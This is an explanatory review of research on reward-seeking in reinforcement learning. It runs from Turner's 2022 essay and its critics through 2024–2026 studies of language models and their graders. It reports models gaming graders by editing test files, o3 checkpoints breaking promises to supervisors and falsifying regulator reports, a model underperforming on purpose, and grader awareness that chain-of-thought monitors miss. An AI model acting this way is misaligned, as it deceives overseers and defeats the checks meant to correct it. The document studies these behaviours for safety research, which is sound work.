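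Finnveden's objection removes the main obstacle in the button example. If the distant button is replaced with a flattering phrase that adds 0.1 to a rater's score, and the model already uses that phrase in one answer out of ten, the phrase will appear about 1,000 times in 10,000 episodes. Training then has plenty of chances to strengthen it, but the result could be just a habit of using that phrase. Many small mismatches could produce many separate habits or one general policy of predicting what the rater likes. Christiano's argument holds only if training produces the general policy. After learning that a new rater disliked flattery, a model with only the habit would go on flattering, while a model that predicts what raters like would stop.

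Turner had also asked for a step-by-step account of how a reward optimizer could arise, and Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these discussions, offered one. In Dai's account, engineers show the agent its reward as an input. A curious agent notices that the number depends on its behavior and considers whether raising it would be good. Even if the agent answers "bad", a slight change toward "good" would increase its expected reward, so training pushes it that way. Pope replied that a policy gradient method cannot anticipate that increase. If the agent never acts on the answer "good", training cannot strengthen that answer. Matthew Gray thought that training could still act directly on any part of the network that already made the agent care about reward. Turner suspected that simpler habits would already be earning the reward, so such a part would add little.

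### How strong a claim?

Byrnes largely agreed with Turner's essay but would have written that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward, and was reluctant to generalize about reinforcement learning agents because they are too diverse. Ngo thought Turner had stated the case far too strongly and disliked the title. Ngo expected most reinforcement learning researchers to give sensible answers if asked about the learning algorithm's optimization target separately from any target the policy may have. Turner had cited a well-known paper, *Reward is Enough*, as a sign that the field did not understand the point. After Ngo quoted its summary, Turner reread the paper and withdrew part of the criticism.

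Much of this is about wording, but Ngo also argued that if reward becomes important to an agent as a means, it could plausibly become an end too. Both he and Turner expected capable agents to think about reward, at least as a means to other things, and Ngo argued that the line between means and ends is not clear-cut in humans. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer does not clearly separate the two, because an agent that seeks reward only to stop training from changing its real goal would also choose reward over the task, at least while training lasts.

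### The choice of algorithm

In the 2022 essay, Turner had already allowed that an agent's goals might depend on the learning algorithm, and said he had not yet analyzed language models that go through reinforcement learning after pretraining. In September 2023, he added a note at the top saying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Developers have used PPO to train language models. A model-free method learns directly which actions have led to reward. A model-based method learns to predict the results of its actions and plans with those predictions, so it can pursue a reward it has never received, as value iteration did in the button example.

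The note did not make Turner much more cautious. Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) states that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. One commenter replied that only capability separates an agent that training has optimized to increase reward from one that is itself motivated to increase it, because sufficiently strong agents will do better if they learn algorithms that adapt to earn reward in new situations. Turner's statement was about the systems of the time and the reply was about stronger ones, so both could be right.

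The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that the 2023 note limited Turner's claim to a narrow and largely obsolete class of algorithms that excludes both humans and language models. Language models learn from text written by people, who plan, so they may learn to plan from it. Gwern also argued that the narrowed claim fails even within that class, because a model-free method can produce a policy that pursues reward.

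Gwern's example has two levers, and at first only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull left, and it keeps pulling left if the engineers stop training and move the reward to the right lever. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can be trained the same way but with its past rewards as inputs. When the reward moves, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its parameters are frozen. Switching off the reward would therefore change its behavior, unlike that of the frozen agent in the maze example. The lever example shows that a model-free method can produce a policy that responds to reward as it runs. It does not show whether the network would choose reward over a task, because the levers offer no task apart from the reward.

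Turner replied that the essay's analysis was limited to the model-free case but its lesson was broader. Turner and Gwern then discussed AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, which searches through possible moves and uses a trained network to judge the positions it reaches. Turner held that AlphaZero as a whole does not optimize for reward, since much of its strength comes from the network, which may have learned to value something that merely accompanied winning. Turner would agree that reward was the target if most of AlphaZero's strength came from searching directly for reward. Gwern saw the network as a shortcut for the search. With enough time, the search reaches the ends of games, where the actual result corrects the network's mistakes. Programs of this kind will give up pieces or territory to make a win more certain, even if they win by less.

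This disagreement is partly about how much each component must contribute before "optimizing for reward" is the right description. It also suggests a test. If engineers reversed the reward for winning in the search and left the network alone, AlphaZero should play to lose near the end of a game, where the search can reach final results, but play mostly as before in the opening, where it relies on the network.

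### Reward as a success metric

In December 2025, a writer on the forum LessWrong proposed a compromise. People use "goal" to mean both target states, the situations an agent tries to bring about, and success metrics, the quantities it uses to represent how valuable a situation is. Eating ice cream is a target state, and the value conveyed by the brain's reward signal is a success metric. On this view, Turner is right that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but wrong to treat reward only as something that shapes them. The writer called the distinction very similar to Mikulik's, with utility as a target state and reward as a success metric, but preferred the new terms because "utility" is often used for both.

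The main argument for the proposal is that an agent that keeps learning while it acts needs reward as a common measure, so that it can weigh what it already knows how to get against the chance of discovering something better. Some agents may work this way, but a policy gradient learner doesn't have to. It can explore because its policy is partly random, and the training process, not the policy, uses the reward to compare the results.

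The writer and Turner differ mostly in vocabulary about an agent that has stopped learning, since both expect it to pursue whatever it has learned to pursue. They could expect different behavior from an agent that keeps learning. If reward is the agent's own measure of success, the agent should leave a familiar reward to try something unfamiliar when it has more to gain from finding out. If reward only shapes the agent's habits, those habits and its designers' settings will determine how much it explores, regardless of how much it stands to gain.

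## Language models and their graders, 2024–2026

Unlike the maze and CoinRun agents, language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Developers first train them to predict huge amounts of text, which includes explanations of reinforcement learning and speculation about AI systems that seize control of their reward. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, often with an automatic grader, such as a set of software tests, that scores the model's answers.

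Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. When an answer earns reward, a policy gradient method makes both the answer and the reasoning before it more likely. If the reasoning happens to include a question about what the tests will check and the answer then scores well, that question will appear more often in later reasoning.

An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in a fraction p of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those attempts but only 50% of the others. Let z be the log-odds of thinking about the grader, ln(p/(1 − p)). With a learning rate of 1, the average policy gradient update changes z by

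Δz = p(1 − p) × (0.6 − 0.5)

The model needs about 1,100 updates to go from thinking about the grader in 1% of attempts to doing so in half of them, or about 100,000 if it starts at 0.01%. These figures assume that the advantage lasts, but it would shrink if the model got better at the tasks in other ways.

### What Turner changed

In December 2025, Turner withdrew one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent started seeking it early in training, when it would not yet know that reward existed. He had pictured a robot trained with a button, and had not realized that language models would already understand reward when reinforcement learning began. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did then. Another reason is that models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs chase reward, and may do the same.

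Turner still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and that realistic reward functions do not represent goals. He also still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer unless someone tries to make one.

People had asked Turner whether "reward hacking", which language models do often, refuted his 2022 essay. He replied that the term covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, a model earns reward through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by changing the mechanism that computes or records the reward (reward tampering). He argues that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

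The distinction is useful, but it doesn't establish a model's motive. A model might hardcode answers out of habit or because it expects the grader to accept them, and the code would look the same. Turner grants that nobody knows how to test reliably why a model acted as it did. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may only be trying to do well or imitating text about AI. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or as an end.

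Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step toward rewriting its own reward function. The model almost never rewrote it. This is evidence about tampering, but a model could strongly pursue high scores from its grader without changing the grading code.

Turner also said he would be proven wrong if someone published a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time, in varied settings. The preference would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. A model that only wrote code in the style its grader scores highest would not count.

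### Several motives that fit the same training

*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motives just as seriously. A model might want high reward for the current episode, a high return for each single action, or influence over how the deployed system behaves, all of which Redwood calls fitness-seeking. A schemer, by contrast, wants influence only because it serves some further goal. A model could also have a patchwork of narrower motives that together happen to score well. Any of these kinds of model could behave nearly optimally in training.

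In one common case, two of the motives coincide exactly. The return for an action at step t is the sum of the rewards that follow it,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ discounts later rewards. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, which equals that reward. A model that cares about the whole episode and one that cares only about its current action will therefore behave identically. Redwood thinks the second might be less dangerous, because it would be close to impossible to take over the world in one action.

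Redwood also suggests why training might favor fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning about why to seek fitness for now, and this reasoning might fade if training never uses it. But Redwood has no measurements to support this, and considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

Redwood suggests "honest tests" to tell some of these motives apart. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container. A model that wants reward now should set its reward to the maximum, while one that wants to be deployed should behave well. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and training against bad results might only teach it to distrust such offers.

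### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, published a way to measure reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be scoring the model in training, testing it, or monitoring it in use.

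As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave the same way. In CoinRun, the coin was at the wall during training, but researchers could separate the two by moving the coin. Adding new training tasks doesn't separate what a grader rewards from what its developers intend as easily, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on those tasks too. The two models should behave differently, however, if they come to believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

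Telling the model so in a prompt works badly, because it may not believe the claim, or it may recognize a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model further, or finetuned it, on thousands of synthetic documents such as news articles, style guides and academic papers. These described a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, over ordinary for-loops. The documents never showed an AI model responding to the grader, so the model could not just copy the behavior. Samuel Marks and colleagues had used similar documents in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) to give a model beliefs about what reward models prefer, and it then behaved accordingly.

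Changing only a model's belief about what the grader prefers is not enough to identify reward-seeking, because a model whose goal is to please users may infer that users like whatever the grader likes. Suppose such a model writes comprehensions 80% of the time after learning that the grader prefers them, and 20% of the time after learning the opposite. The 60-point difference looks like reward-seeking, even though the model's only goal is to please users. Højmark and colleagues encountered this problem in early trials. After a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must agree with the law and wrote comprehensions.

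Their solution was to give the grader a rival in the same set of documents. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another authority D, such as users, prefers its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy's answers show the feature, then

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

The user-pleasing model would now write comprehensions 20% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, so its gap would be −60 points, correctly showing that it sides with users. A model whose coding style is a fixed habit would have a gap near zero.

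The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate R with ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction. A nine-point rise changes the log-odds by 0.36 if it starts at 50% and by 2.4 if it starts at 90%.

To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right authority every time. For example, the grader-pleasing version favored the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version being weakly trained and the original model already leaning toward the grader. That is plausible, since the training did shift the gap toward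 users, but it means the sign of a small gap is not very reliable.

### The o3 checkpoints

The team then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Besides comprehensions, the documents covered two other matters of coding style, quotation marks and error handling. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of the rivals against each other, the degree to which the model favored one over the other changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to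 any authority they read about.

Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding assignment only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

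| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

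The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read the documents, so they did not make an honest model dishonest. The other copy changed much more. It mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less than before, possibly because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. That effect should be similar in both copies, so it does not easily explain the difference between them.

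These results bear on Christiano's 2022 argument that training should eventually favor systems that choose whatever they expect to bring reward. The late checkpoint's behavior reversed when the model learned something new about its grader, at least in these tests, and a collection of fixed habits would not do that. But this does not make it a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because it never had to choose between reward and the task. Breaking the promise still completes the task, and so does writing code with either kind of quotation mark.

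Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. For comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models had apparently learned something more general than that trick. This is some evidence that specification gaming and reward-seeking can increase together, although a model can have one without the other.

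### How far the measurement reaches

All the evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) gives a reason not to generalize from it. The paper tracks a different set of behaviors, including deception and resistance to oversight, through the reinforcement learning of the open model OLMo-3. The rate of these behaviors was 25.0% before reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% after about 200 steps, and fell to 11.8% by the end. Extrapolating from the first 200 steps would have wrongly predicted a final rate above the starting one.

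The finetuning may also change more than the intended belief. *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking*, a follow-up to the July paper, describes teaching Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too well on a test. The model sometimes concluded that this had already happened, and did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer able to do well. The team did not broadly compare models before and after finetuning on unrelated prompts, so such side effects could have influenced the o3 results. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because models sometimes failed to mention the new information during a task even though they could recite it when asked.

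Safety training appears to reduce the behavior. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test on o3, in which the prompt gives an instruction but also hints that reward depends on doing the opposite. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released version of o3, which had been through safety training. The late checkpoint ignored the hint when the field was labeled "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it was not just following any hint. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that a human would review its reasoning if it did, and it often reasoned its way to the conclusion that this was a bluff.

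In the discussion of that test, one commenter argued that only a model close to wanting reward for its own sake would cheat so openly, because a schemer would avoid giving itself away. One of the researchers disagreed, arguing that the model had been trained only for capabilities and so had little reason to think that cheating in a toy test would have bad consequences for it. The researcher added that the model's long, tangled reasoning would support almost any interpretation, and concluded that the two motives may be hard to tell apart in practice.

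The July measurements don't settle this either, because their definition of reward-seeking includes both motives. In the follow-up, the team guesses that current models mostly try to please the grader as an end in itself. The team also proposes testing this by changing what a model believes about the grader's power instead of the grader's preferences. A model that seeks reward as a means should lose interest in a grader that cannot affect its long-term goal, while one that seeks approval as an end should keep trying to please it.

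### Looking for the grader inside the model

Anthropic has looked directly for representations of the grader, as Mikulik had hoped researchers would do with goals. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, reports on a somewhat different version of that model during training. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short text descriptions. Because the tool sometimes invents things, they checked its results with a second method.

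In some coding tasks, the model often represented that a grader would score it, almost always without mentioning this in its text. Usually the model seemed to represent only that a grader existed, but sometimes it seemed to be working out how to satisfy the grader. Both patterns became more common as training went on, mainly in tasks where the researchers had judged the grader easy to exploit. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer cases.

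To test whether these representations affected behavior, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on a phrase about writing code with its activity on similar phrases that also mentioned grading. They used the difference to suppress the representations of a grader while the model worked. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it was following instructions. Its reward also fell, which suggests that the grader had been rewarding these habits. The content of its solutions stayed mostly the same.

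In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the July study, Højmark and colleagues call these findings evidence of grader awareness, not a direct measurement of reward-seeking. The suppression experiment shows a little more than awareness, because a representation of the grader helped cause some behavior that earned reward. But the effects were mostly superficial, and Anthropic saw no sign that grader awareness was seriously harming the model's alignment.

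The model showed little awareness of the grader when it did real work inside the company, so the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The model's presentation habits then appeared less often and its reward fell, but its awareness of the grader declined only modestly. Something else in the training prompts must therefore also have been encouraging those habits.
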